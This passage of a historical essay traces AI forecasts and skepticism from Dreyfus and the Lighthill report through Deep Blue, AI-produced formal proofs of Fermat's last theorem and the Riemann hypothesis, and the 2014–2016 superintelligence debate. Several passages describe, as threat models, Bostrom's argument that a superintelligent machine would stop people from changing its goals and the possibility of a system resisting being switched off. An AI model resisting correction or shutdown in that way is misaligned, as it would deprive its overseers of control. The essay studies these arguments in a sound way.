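Dreyfus explained the failures with an example from chess. A player whose thoughts Newell and Simon had recorded first noticed that an enemy rook was undefended, and only then worked through possible moves. Newell and Simon themselves estimated that people consider fewer than 100 positions before a move, so Dreyfus thought the player could not have found the rook by checking every piece. He concluded that people first "zero in" on a promising area through a vague awareness of the whole board, and then "count out" the alternatives. Because he thought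 digital computers could only count out, he classed the translation of natural language among the activities that were "totally intractable" for them.

Dreyfus was right to doubt the forecasts. A computer first beat the world chess champion in a match in 1997, 40 years after the forecast rather than ten. But he underestimated digital computers, which now translate well. In his defense, he was criticizing programs whose rules people had written, while today's systems learn from examples. However, he also wrote that significant progress in such areas had to await "computers of an entirely different sort", and that progress came on digital computers.

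### The Lighthill report

In Britain the Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, commissioned a review of AI from Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids. In the *Lighthill Report* (1973), he presented himself as a lay person who had spent two months on the subject. He approved in principle of advanced automation, for its practical uses, and of computer models of the brain, for their value to biology and psychology. He doubted the work in between, which he called "building robots". This included most programs that played chess or solved puzzles, as well as actual robots. He thought only contributions to the other two areas could justify this work, and he found few.

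Lighthill's general explanation was the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program must search. If each position in a game allows 30 moves, a program must consider 900 positions to look two moves ahead, 810,000 to look four ahead, and 729 million to look six ahead. A computer a thousand times faster can therefore search only about two moves further. Programs succeeded when people supplied detailed knowledge that narrowed the search, so Lighthill gave the people the credit. Chess programs of the time played at the level of county club players, and he wrote that "the intelligence contribution is human", while the computer offered speed, reliability and obedience. IBM's salesmen had said much the same, with weaker evidence.

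Scientists had written to Lighthill that the 1980s might bring an all-purpose intelligence on a human scale, and that machine intelligence might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He was right to doubt both dates, and to report that general systems able to learn from a large body of knowledge were unlikely in the 20th century. He was less accurate when he judged whole problems hopeless. He wrote that handwriting recognition "appears completely out of reach", but computers now read handwriting routinely.

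Lighthill also refused to consider anything after 2000, which he called "too uncertain to justify mentioning". That was a sensible rule for a council awarding grants, but it meant that his report did not prompt readers to ask what machines more capable than people might do. I. J. Good, whom Lighthill lists among the people on whose work he drew, had already argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would leave human intelligence far behind.

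Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh, complained in a reply printed with Lighthill's report that Lighthill had only read the leading Americans' papers and had not consulted them. He compared robots to wind tunnels, which engineers build to test theories of flight. He thought the real link between automation and biology was a theory of intelligence, which was still at a primitive stage. John McCarthy, in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, also thought Lighthill had missed the field's main purpose, the study of problem solving in general. Lighthill had pointed out that conventional engineering already landed aircraft better than people did. McCarthy answered that such systems rely on radio signals and a clear runway, and that landing a plane on a dirt strip with cows on it would need AI.

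But McCarthy conceded that inventors of general problem-solving schemes had published predictions with dates, and that "regrettably they were mistaken". He asked them to express their hopes more cautiously. He also accused colleagues of writing "look ma, no hands" papers, which announce that a computer has done something new without explaining how.

### Did the report cause the cuts?

*Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025), an article by the Royal Society's modern records archivist, attributes a rapid loss of funding for basic AI research in Britain to the report. No comparable British effort began until 1982. This is much better evidence of influence than the IBM story, because the council itself commissioned the skeptical argument and the loss of funding followed.

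The council may already have wanted that answer, though. In *What is science for?*, Agar (2020) found that the council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer, and that Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research is closely tied to practical problems. Edinburgh wanted an expensive American computer, and its AI department was quarreling over administration and machine time. The report gave the council public reasons for caution, but cost and disappointing results could have led to cuts without it.

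In the United States, ARPA also cut its AI funding in the early 1970s, which supports this reading. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec, whom Garvey quotes, recalled that researchers felt unable to promise less in a new proposal than in the last one, "so they promised more". ARPA then cut some contracts worth $2 million a year to almost nothing.

### The expert-systems boom

AI recovered in the 1980s through expert systems, programs that apply knowledge collected from specialists such as doctors or chemists. Their chief promoter was Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's. When Japan announced a ten-year "Fifth Generation" computing project worth about $500 million, Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck warned in a 1983 book that it could make Japan the world's dominant industrial power. The United States soon started the Strategic Computing Initiative, a military program budgeted at about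 $1 billion over a decade, and Britain and the European Community funded programs of their own. Garvey points out that the Japanese project included no plans for commercial products, and he attributes the new funding to fear of a rival's AI, at a time when promises about AI could no longer raise money.

Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, noted in 1983 that the Japanese were aiming at roughly what Simon and Newell had described as close in 1958. The goal was therefore already long overdue when the boom began.

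*The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a panel at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, where some researchers anticipated trouble. Drew McDermott described a worst case, which he called the "AI winter" and thought unlikely, in which the military program failed, every start-up collapsed and funding disappeared within five years. Roger Schank admitted that ten years earlier he had expected to solve his research problems in a decade, and that he might not solve them in fifty years. He also described a property developer who wanted to build an industrial park solely for expert-systems companies.

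Much of McDermott's scenario came true. According to the encyclopedia article *AI winter*, the market for Lisp machines, computers built to run AI programs, collapsed in 1987, and the Strategic Computing Initiative stopped new spending on AI in 1988. Expert systems had sold well, but many did not perform as their makers had promised.

### Working under other names

In McDermott's worst case, researchers would also hurriedly rename their projects, but such renaming had already begun. In his comment on Lighthill's report, the Cambridge computer scientist Roger Needham called "artificial intelligence" a "rather pernicious label" and suggested that people forget it. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who worked at Edinburgh, proposed the name "cognitive science" in his own comment, and Bushell writes that Longuet-Higgins preferred it for himself. British funders returned to the subject in 1982 under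 the title "Intelligent Knowledge-Based Systems". *Conjoined Twins*, a historical column in Communications of the ACM, describes expert systems and knowledge-based systems as alternatives to a "tainted brand". Later, many researchers worked under names such as machine learning, pattern recognition and informatics.

Researchers who used other names for their work were not always trying to hide its connection to AI. Samuel had put "machine learning" in a title in 1959, and Dreyfus treated pattern recognition as an established area in 1965. Researchers often had good reason to prefer a precise name, and Lighthill had predicted that AI would split into specialties tied to their applications. The AI effect also contributed, since the field shrank whenever conventional methods improved, as Communications of the ACM notes. Whether work counted as AI also depended on where researchers happened to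 work. A route-finding algorithm that three researchers developed for a robot in 1968 counts as AI, while a closely related earlier one by Edsger Dijkstra does not.

Researchers also became more cautious as the field took new names. At the 1984 panel, McDermott wanted them to prevent a winter by "disciplining ourselves and educating the public". The journalist Mitchell Waldrop asked them to address the public's fears as well, and said there was no point in dismissing these as neurotic. Schank replied that the beliefs of big business mattered, not those of the general public. Waldrop's list of fears concerned jobs, privacy and conformity. The argument about machines beyond human control hardly came up, so the panel did not reject it.

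### "What if we succeed?"

In *Facing AI extinction*, a comment article published in New Scientist in April 2023, the machine-learning researcher David Krueger argued that this history still shapes the field. He wrote that after several hype cycles, most researchers had by 2012 stopped asking "what if we succeed at replicating human intelligence?" and had turned to specific tasks such as autonomous driving. When concerns about extinction resurfaced outside the field, prominently after 2014, he thought researchers were too quick to call the outsiders ignorant and their worries science fiction, and were often ignorant of the arguments. He based this on his ten years in the field and offered no survey.

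Some of the evidence fits the view that the AI winters made researchers wary of bold claims. In 1972 scientists were willing to tell Lighthill that machines might surpass people, and by 1984 their successors were mostly worried about promising too much. But researchers were dismissing such claims before the winters. Bellman called forecasts about AI unscientific in 1958, and Samuel rejected Wiener's warning about control in 1960, when optimism about AI was high and no boom had yet failed.

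A simpler explanation for researchers' silence about AI risk before 2012 is that AI systems were weak. Researchers whose programs struggled to tell objects apart had little reason to plan for programs that could outwit them. Until neural networks began to improve quickly in 2012, Krueger did not expect human-level AI in his lifetime. He also assumed that other researchers had good reasons not to worry, which suggests that a field's silence can reassure newcomers.

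If weak systems were the only reason researchers dismissed AI risk, their concern should have risen as the systems improved after 2012, whereas professional habit would have made it lag behind. Krueger still found many researchers downplaying the danger in 2023, after a decade of rapid progress, which is some evidence that habit mattered. But researchers may also have studied the arguments and found them weak, thought present harms more urgent, or had employers who preferred not to discuss the matter. The field's history probably explains researchers' scorn for the arguments better than it explains their doubts.

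Failed forecasts are better evidence about when a technology will arrive than about its consequences. Simon's chess forecast was off by a factor of four. Someone who had learned from that error would have allowed much more time in the next forecast, but could still have asked what people should do when the machine arrived.

### Names in law and politics

Governments' definitions of AI also have practical effects. In February 2025 the European Commission issued guidelines on the definition of an AI system in the EU's AI Act, which exclude simple statistical methods. A company whose product falls outside the definition has no duties under the Act for that product. Companies in Europe can therefore argue in their legal defense that a product is only statistics, if the statistics are simple enough. The exclusion is reasonable for a program that calculates an average, but it depends on the method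 rather than on how people use the result.

American officials have moved in the opposite direction. An executive order of September 29, 2026 told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" for all AI, though the law firm Arnold & Porter explained that November that the order did not change the legal definition. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI that would greatly exceed the best people at nearly all intellectual tasks, and the argument about loss of control is mainly about such systems. An official who reads the new term in a memo cannot tell whether it refers to a spam filter or to such a system. Needham complained in 1973 that "artificial intelligence" was too indefinite for anyone to have a coherent policy about it, and the new name is just as broad.

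## Chess and mathematics as tests of machine intelligence

A critic can find out what machines can do by naming a task in advance and seeing whether a machine performs it, rather than by arguing over names, but few early critics would commit themselves. Paul Armer, a computing specialist at the RAND Corporation, catalogued the arguments against machine intelligence in *Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines* (1960). One was that a computer is a slave that does only what people tell it, which was also Samuel's answer to Wiener that year. Armer complained that critics kept raising the minimum standard for intelligence to keep it above what machines could do.

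Armer also reported a more specific demand from a discussant who would not accept that machines think until one proved Fermat's last theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat had claimed a proof in the margin of a book in 1637, but nobody had found a proof by 1960. The test was severe, but everyone could agree on whether a machine had passed it. Chess offered a similarly clear test, which machines passed sooner.

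### Deep Blue

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the 1979 book that made Tesler's theorem famous, Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no chess program would ever beat everyone. As Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, recounts in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter expected that programs able to beat anyone would "not be exclusively chess programs". They would have general intelligence and be as temperamental as people, so one might refuse a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. Davis remembers finding the prediction far-fetched even in 1979, though he allows that hindsight may have affected his memory.

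IBM's Deep Blue only played chess. According to the Washington Examiner, it could examine 200 million positions a second, or about 36 billion in the three minutes a player has on average for a move. The number of possible positions grows exponentially with the number of moves, so 36 billion is enough to cover every line of play only about seven moves ahead, counting both players' moves. Chess programs look further by abandoning a line as soon as it is clear that one player would avoid it, which at best doubles the depth.

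At the end of each line of moves it searched, Deep Blue had to estimate who was winning. It used a weighted score, as Samuel's checkers program had, but its engineers set most of the weights by hand with advice from the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. People therefore supplied much of the chess knowledge and the machine supplied the speed, as Lighthill had said of the programs of 1973.

Deep Blue first played the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in February 1996. It won the opening game but lost the match 4 to 2, according to Scientific American's *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*. In May 1997 an improved version beat him 3.5 to 2.5. Kasparov had never lost a match before. Chabris writes in *Brave New Chess World* that the machine's play in the second game shocked even its builders.

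A columnist in the Denver newspaper Westword argued that Deep Blue did exactly what its human handlers told it to do, and called it "a glorified washer-dryer" with a chess opening stuffed inside. But as Turing had pointed out in 1950, determining a machine's output is not the same as knowing it in advance, and none of the handlers could have beaten Kasparov.

Some experts had also been too cautious in their predictions. Drew McDermott, who had warned of an AI winter in 1984, told his students after the 1996 match that computers would need many years to challenge the best players. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), he admitted that he had been wrong and observed that many people were rushing to say that Deep Blue was not actually intelligent.

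### Hofstadter's change of mind

Hofstadter had changed his mind about chess more than a year before Kasparov's defeat. On February 19, 1996, after a match in which Deep Blue won only the first game, The Spokesman-Review quoted him as calling that win a watershed that had nothing to do with computers becoming intelligent. "I used to think chess required thought," he said, adding that he now realized it did not.

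This looks like the behavior Armer complained about. Hofstadter had named a task, explained what a machine would need in order to do it, and dropped it as a test when a machine came close.

However, Hofstadter's 1979 prediction was conditional: if a program could beat everyone at chess, it would be generally intelligent. Deep Blue could not play checkers, let alone talk about poetry. Keeping this condition after 1997 would have meant calling Deep Blue generally intelligent, which nobody who knew how it worked believed it was. Hofstadter gave up the condition and said openly that he had been wrong. Few people would call a person generally intelligent either if that person played superb chess but could do nothing else.

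The revision was mostly correct, though the lesson is narrower than Hofstadter's remark. Deep Blue showed that a machine can play championship chess without thinking as people do, but its match against Kasparov is not evidence that people play without thought. Kasparov could not have examined billions of positions, so he must have picked out promising moves in some other way, perhaps by the "zeroing in" that Dreyfus described.

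Kasparov drew a different conclusion. In Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, he described a pawn sacrifice in the first game of the 1996 match as "a wonderful and extremely human move". He was judging the machine by its moves, while Hofstadter was judging it by how it found them. Hofstadter still cared about method in 2013, when The Dish quoted a profile in The Atlantic in which he complained that very few people were interested in how human intelligence works and said that his question was what thinking is. Deep Blue provided almost no evidence on that question. Kasparov's way of judging is more useful to anyone who has to play or compete against a machine, because the machine's method does not change who wins.

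### Experiments with the public

Hofstadter had a good reason to stop treating chess as a test of intelligence, but people may also stop counting abilities as signs of intelligence for worse reasons. Madrigal's *Computers Aren't So Smart, After All* describes an old Atlantic article in which Fred Hapgood argued that people value whatever only people can do, regardless of its difficulty. Because computers were so good at logic, Hapgood expected people would eventually respect only emotional understanding.

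In 2023, Stanford psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin published five studies with 5,111 participants that tested a related idea. They had noticed that when people discussed the victories of AlphaGo, a program that beat the best players of the board game Go, the conversation turned to what AI still could not do. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) explains how the studies worked.

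Santoro and Monin listed 20 human attributes. People share ten of them with AI, such as using language, using logic and remembering things. The other ten, such as having a sense of humor, being moral and feeling love, seemed distinctive to people. A survey of about 200 people confirmed the division. Respondents rated humans as more capable on all 20, but by a small margin on the shared attributes and a large one on the distinctive ones.

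In the main experiment, half of about 800 people read an article about advances in AI, and the other half read one about the remarkable attributes of trees, so that both groups read about something impressive and nonhuman. Everyone then rated how essential each of the 20 attributes was to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than those who had read about trees did.

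Further studies checked whether the shift could instead come from thinking of any nonhuman thing in human terms, or from participants giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. In the last study, participants who only learned that AI was improving also showed the shift.

Santoro and Monin had also predicted that people would downgrade the shared attributes, but participants who read about AI considered logic and language just as essential to being human as the other participants did. The result therefore supports only half of Hapgood's prediction. The psychologists called their finding "the AI effect", although that name usually describes critics who do downgrade such abilities.

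Neither Simmons nor the psychologists' own summary for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, reports the size of the shift. With about 400 people in each group, a difference of roughly 0.14 standard deviations is enough for statistical significance, so the shift could be significant but too small to notice in ordinary life. Santoro and Monin also collected their data before ChatGPT made language models familiar, and they wondered whether regular users still feel threatened.

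The participants were members of the public, and they answered a question about humanity rather than about intelligence or danger. An engineer who calls a language model "just statistics" may want to defend the idea that humans are unique, or may know how the model works. These experiments cannot distinguish between those explanations, so they are weak grounds for dismissing what engineers say.

### Fermat's last theorem after Wiles

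The test that Armer's discussant had proposed had little value left by the time a machine produced a proof of Fermat's last theorem. The British mathematician Andrew Wiles had already proved the theorem in 1995. Bailey (2026) recalls in *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* that Wiles's paper ran to 129 pages, and that he needed his former student Richard Taylor to help him repair an error in the 1993 version.

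In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that one of its models had translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of an argument down to the axioms of mathematics. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year, £1 million grant to do similar work, had assumed the company's first email came from a crank. In *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, he reported that he had compiled the code and that it was correct.

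The formal proof has more than 13.4 million lines and follows a 1995 account of Wiles's argument. It covers prime exponents of 17 and above, and an earlier formal proof by other mathematicians covers the smaller odd primes. Buzzard wrote that mathematically it "tells us essentially nothing", since he had already been 99.9 percent sure that the theorem's proof was right. He was impressed that the AI had worked through thousands of pages of literature in 11 days, and he expected that mathematicians would soon check new research in the same way and discover which published arguments are incomplete.

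The discussant of 1960 could reasonably have rejected this result, because he presumably wanted a machine to find a new proof, and the model already had Wiles's. Once a person has solved a problem, it is no longer a good test of a machine's originality, because the machine can learn the answer. Skeptics and enthusiasts therefore needed an unsolved problem.

### Claims and results, 2025 to 2026

For a while skeptics were right to ask whether the results were original. In October 2025 an OpenAI researcher announced that the company's model GPT-5 had found solutions to several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Many readers thought the model had solved open problems, but it had found solutions already in print. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, explained the mistake in *Erdosgate*.

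Mathematicians' opinions had nonetheless begun to change. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) dates the change to July 2025, when several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. Olympiad problems have known answers, but because of the result, mathematicians who had dismissed the models as too error-prone started trying them.

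In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points in the plane. Marcus called the result "clearly impressive" in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines* (2026), but urged readers to look at the fine print. In September OpenAI released a proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster told Scientific American that this was "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", though he raised questions about where the proof had come from.

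### The Riemann hypothesis

The best-known open problem in mathematics was by then the Riemann hypothesis of 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for numbers s greater than 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the zeta function to complex numbers. Riemann conjectured that all the points where the extended function equals zero, apart from a well-understood set of "trivial" ones, have a real part of ½. The positions of these zeros determine how far the prime numbers can stray from their expected distribution.

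A standard formula estimates how many primes lie below a number x. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the estimate is off by less than (√x · ln x)/(8π) for every x above a few thousand. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below one trillion. The hypothesis implies that the estimate there is off by less than 1.1 million, and the actual error is about 38,000. A computer can check the bound for individual values of x, but establishing it for all of them requires a proof.

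In August 2026 Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of its model Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. In the attempt, Claude had improved a related result, raising the proven minimum share of zeros that lie where Riemann predicted from 41.6 percent to 67.2 percent. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* described the problem as "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". That was reasonable, since a proof must cover every zero.

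On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, along with a more general version. The proof filled about 17 million lines of Lean. Yates (2026) reports in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that by the next day mathematicians had independently run the code with several checking programs. They also confirmed that it stated the real hypothesis, altered no definitions and exploited no loophole in the software. The Lean community expressed "full confidence" in the proof in an announcement quoted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026).

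Alpöge's own statement, much of which Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, shows roughly who did what. Alpöge planned to combine two quite different ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he steered the model to the right place to try them. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", with dozens of steps that amazed him. The argument builds on a method that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov had devised for an easier version of the problem, but nobody had published the decisive steps for the model to copy.

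Hardly anyone had expected the proof so soon. Just before the announcement, forecasters on Metaculus expected the hypothesis to be settled in about 2035, and as recently as July their forecast had been in the 2040s. Claude was no better at predicting its own success. In an exchange that the forecaster Peter Wildeford posted, it estimated a 0.05 percent chance of a proof within a 40-day window and called any estimate above 0.5 percent badly miscalibrated.

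### Is it a proof if nobody understands it?

Many mathematicians accepted the result with astonishment. Yates thought people would remember it as the moment when AI overtook humans in arguably their most difficult mental endeavor. On December 1 hundreds of people crowded into a Cambridge lecture theater to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne explain the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. The software developer Neal McBurnett hoped the proof would convince people who still thought AI was "just autocompleting like a spell check". But his essay *After the heroes* (2026) also quotes Buzzard as saying in late November that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

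In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that a proof should be something people can grasp, share and check without trusting anyone else. For most of history, whoever proved a theorem had to understand the ideas that make it true, and those ideas then helped other mathematicians prove more. In their view, a formal proof of millions of lines neither provides that understanding nor helps mathematicians prove more.

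De Toffoli and Duede's argument can be read as another case of raising the bar after a machine has cleared it. Many mathematicians have regarded formal proof as the gold standard, and have justified ordinary proofs on the grounds that they could in principle be formalized. De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge both points, and suggest that the large number of AI-generated formal proofs may lead mathematicians to articulate a new ideal. If a person had written the same 17 million lines, probably no one would have called the triumph empty.

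The distinction between a correct proof and an illuminating one is older than language models. In 1979, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko questioned whether the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem was a proof in the traditional sense, because no person could survey it. The mathematician Terence Tao made a similar, more practical point in a lecture in the summer of 2026, before the Riemann proof. McBurnett reports that Tao wanted mathematicians to care less about who proves something first and more about "proof digestion", the work of explaining, reviewing and simplifying results. On this view, De Toffoli and Duede are right about what mathematics is for, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the machine did nothing difficult. Their word "empty" encourages that conclusion, although their argument about understanding does not support it.

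The Clay Mathematics Institute has to decide the matter in practice, because in 2000 it offered $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Forshaw (2026) reports in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* that the institute's president, Martin Bridson, said the rules came from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute had not yet decided whether to pay. It had set its test in advance without considering that a machine might do much of the work.

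### A limit that machines share with people

The day before Alpöge's announcement, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, described a search involving elliptic curves that showed the technology's current limits. Elliptic curves are equations of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. A curve's rank is roughly the number of independent starting points needed to generate all of its solutions in fractions. Most curves have rank 0 or 1, and mathematicians have spent decades looking for curves of higher rank.

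Noam Elkies of Harvard found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and he and Zev Klagsbrun reached 29 in 2024. In August 2026 Alpöge and Ava Howell, a systems engineer, announced curves of rank at least 30 and then 31. Bischoff notes in *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* that Claude needed days for a search that had taken mathematicians years. By November searchers had searched an estimated 10 billion billion curves and found three of rank at least 32.

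All the record curves came from a technique that Elkies devised in 2006. Andrej Dujella of the University of Zagreb called AI a real participant in the search, but pointed out that a human had built the geometric object the search depends on. No one knows whether ranks have an upper limit. Blair Butler, one of the searchers, thought that answering this would take a "genuine new idea", and his collaborator Lewis Combes saw no sign that anyone had one.

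This case resembles Deep Blue in that people supplied the insight and machines supplied the speed, and it is a good reason not to treat every record as a discovery. It is weaker evidence of a limit specific to AI, because no mathematician knows how to settle the question about ranks either. Within a day, Alpöge had also announced a proof for which, by his account, the model supplied many of the ideas.

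### From passed tests to risk

The Riemann proof refutes the claim that language models can only repeat mathematics they have already seen. It also differs from Deep Blue's victory in a way that matters for risk, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude is a general language model that people also use for programming and research. Hofstadter could fairly argue in 1996 that Deep Blue could do nothing else, but that defense does not work for Claude.

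Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long argued that advanced AI could cause human extinction, considers the proof a serious warning. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that for three decades the Riemann hypothesis was the one mathematical result people had named in advance as a sign of dangerously advanced AI, though he does not say how many people named it. He mainly argues that the methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. He compared the proof to a company announcing that it had produced a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 percent, which is below weapons grade, though the same process might enrich it further.

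The proof checker Lean rejects a faulty step at once, so a model can try many approaches and easily discard the failures, and people can accept the result before they understand it. Wiener had feared that people would understand a machine's work too late to correct it. A checker removes much of that danger for mathematical proofs. Most activities through which AI could do great harm, such as running a company or a military operation, have no such checker, so success in mathematics is limited evidence of skill at them.

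Some parts of AI research are easier to test than others. Engineers can quickly measure whether a change makes a program faster or raises a model's score on a set of problems, but they have no comparably reliable way to measure whether a model will behave as they want in an unfamiliar situation. If Yudkowsky is right that AI improves fastest where people can test its work, it may speed up the development of more capable systems before it helps make them safe.

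A skeptic can reply that neither chess nor mathematics tests for agency. Producing a proof is no evidence that a system would pursue an objective for months or resist being switched off, and Deep Blue played chess better than any person without endangering anyone. The harm a capable system can do also depends on what people connect it to and how closely they watch it. Examining the model's mathematics cannot reveal these facts about companies and governments.

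Simon expected a computer chess champion decades too soon and McDermott years too late, and a week-old Metaculus forecast was off by about nine years. About three months passed between Scientific American's report that the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to a solution and the announcement of a proof. Because experts have erred in both directions, a government that plans to act only after AI passes a particular test cannot count on a long warning.

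## The superintelligence debate of 2014 to 2016

In 2014, the warnings that Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good had given in the 1960s again reached a wide public. That May, the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in a newspaper article that it was a mistake to dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction. They argued that people would prepare if a superior alien civilization announced it would arrive in a few decades, but that the world was doing little to prepare for AI.

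That summer the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. He argued that a machine much smarter than people would have reason to stop them from changing its goals, so its makers would have to get the goals right beforehand. By December the media were "buzzing with concerns", according to the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014). In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tegmark had co-founded, published an open letter asking for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" as well as more capable. The entrepreneur Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million for such research, and by the end of 2016 its grantees had published 43 peer-reviewed papers, according to the institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017).

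Some AI researchers shared the worry, and Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a 2015 blog post, listed prominent examples. But many people who were building AI systems at the time thought the worry was premature.

### Overpopulation on Mars

The best-known reply came from Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and led Google's deep-learning project before he became chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. In a February 2015 interview in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on preventing evil AI, just as he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He said AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but that this was too far off for him to know how to work on it productively. At a conference the next year, he said he did not object to committees studying the question but did not want to sit on one, as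 Fortune (2016) reported.

Ng thought the danger was remote for a technical reason. Almost all the value of AI at the time came from supervised learning, in which a program learns to match inputs to outputs from examples that people have labeled, such as photographs marked "dog". He told Fortune (2015) that this was "such a narrow form of learning" that talk of superintelligence was overblown. He also pointed out that machine translators had read nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world, far more than any person could, and still translated worse than people. Since more data had not closed the gap, he concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms.

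This was a good argument in 2015, but it does not support a figure of hundreds of years. In an essay republished as *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, Ng wrote that he and his colleagues all hoped for a breakthrough beyond supervised learning and that "none of us can predict when there will be one". If so, he could not have known that it was centuries away.

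In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind most later language models. These models did not need people to label their data, because the next word in any text serves as the label for the words before it. They still learn a mapping from X to Y, as Ng had described, but he was wrong to infer that a system trained this way would have to be narrow.

Ng also argued that intelligence does not imply sentience. This does not answer Bostrom's argument, just as Samuel's denial that machines have a will did not answer Wiener's. Ng told Garling (2015), in *Google Brain's Co-inventor Tells Why He's Building Chinese Neural Networks*, that hype about killer robots distracted from a real problem, the loss of jobs, and gave the example of 3.5 million American truck drivers. In the Splinter interview, he predicted machines so powerful that "we no longer understand how they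 came up with a novel move". Wiener had feared this, but Ng was explaining why computers would come to look creative.

### Etzioni's poll and the reply

Oren Etzioni, chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, a research nonprofit in Seattle, took a similar view. "AI is neither good nor evil. It's a tool," he told GeekWire. In 2016 he tried to find out what other experts thought.

AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that in March the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent an anonymous survey on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its Fellows, whom it honors for long and significant contributions to the field. The survey quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. Its only question was when "we will achieve Superintelligence".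 Eighty Fellows (41 percent) replied. None chose the next 10 years, 6 (7.5 percent) chose 10 to 25 years, 54 (67.5 percent) chose more than 25 years, and 20 (25 percent) chose never.

Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review that September, under a headline stating that the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He counted anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and by that definition 92.5 percent of the replies supported his view.

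Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied to Etzioni in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that his poll had not asked about a threat. Russell, one of the best-known people warning of the danger, had taken part and chosen "more than 25 years". Bostrom had written that an approaching breakthrough was "no part of the argument in this book", and he thought experts gave too little weight to late dates. They added that, by Etzioni's logic, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

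Dafoe and Russell were right that "not soon" does not mean "not a threat", but some of their evidence was weaker. They cited a survey by Bostrom and Vincent Müller in which more than half of the respondents among the 100 most-cited AI researchers saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or catastrophically, but only 29 of the 100 had replied. They also remarked that Etzioni's headline could just as easily have said that 75 percent of experts thought superintelligence inevitable, but choosing a date in a poll does not imply certainty. Dafoe was not a neutral judge of the dispute, since he was a research associate at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, as FHI noted.

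In a November 2 response, Etzioni apologized for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and added that the White House's new report on AI had eased that concern somewhat.

### The Stanford panel

Etzioni also served on the 17-member panel that wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), the first report of Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). The roboticist Rodney Brooks was another member. The panel's task was to describe how AI might affect a typical North American city by 2030, and it left out military uses.

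The panel "found no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", reasoning that nobody had developed machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent" or was likely to in the near future. This was a defensible judgment in 2016. The panel's overview went further and said, without giving an argument, that a race of superhuman robots was not on the horizon "or probably even possible". In IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, Russell was surprised that AI researchers themselves now claimed such AI was impossible.

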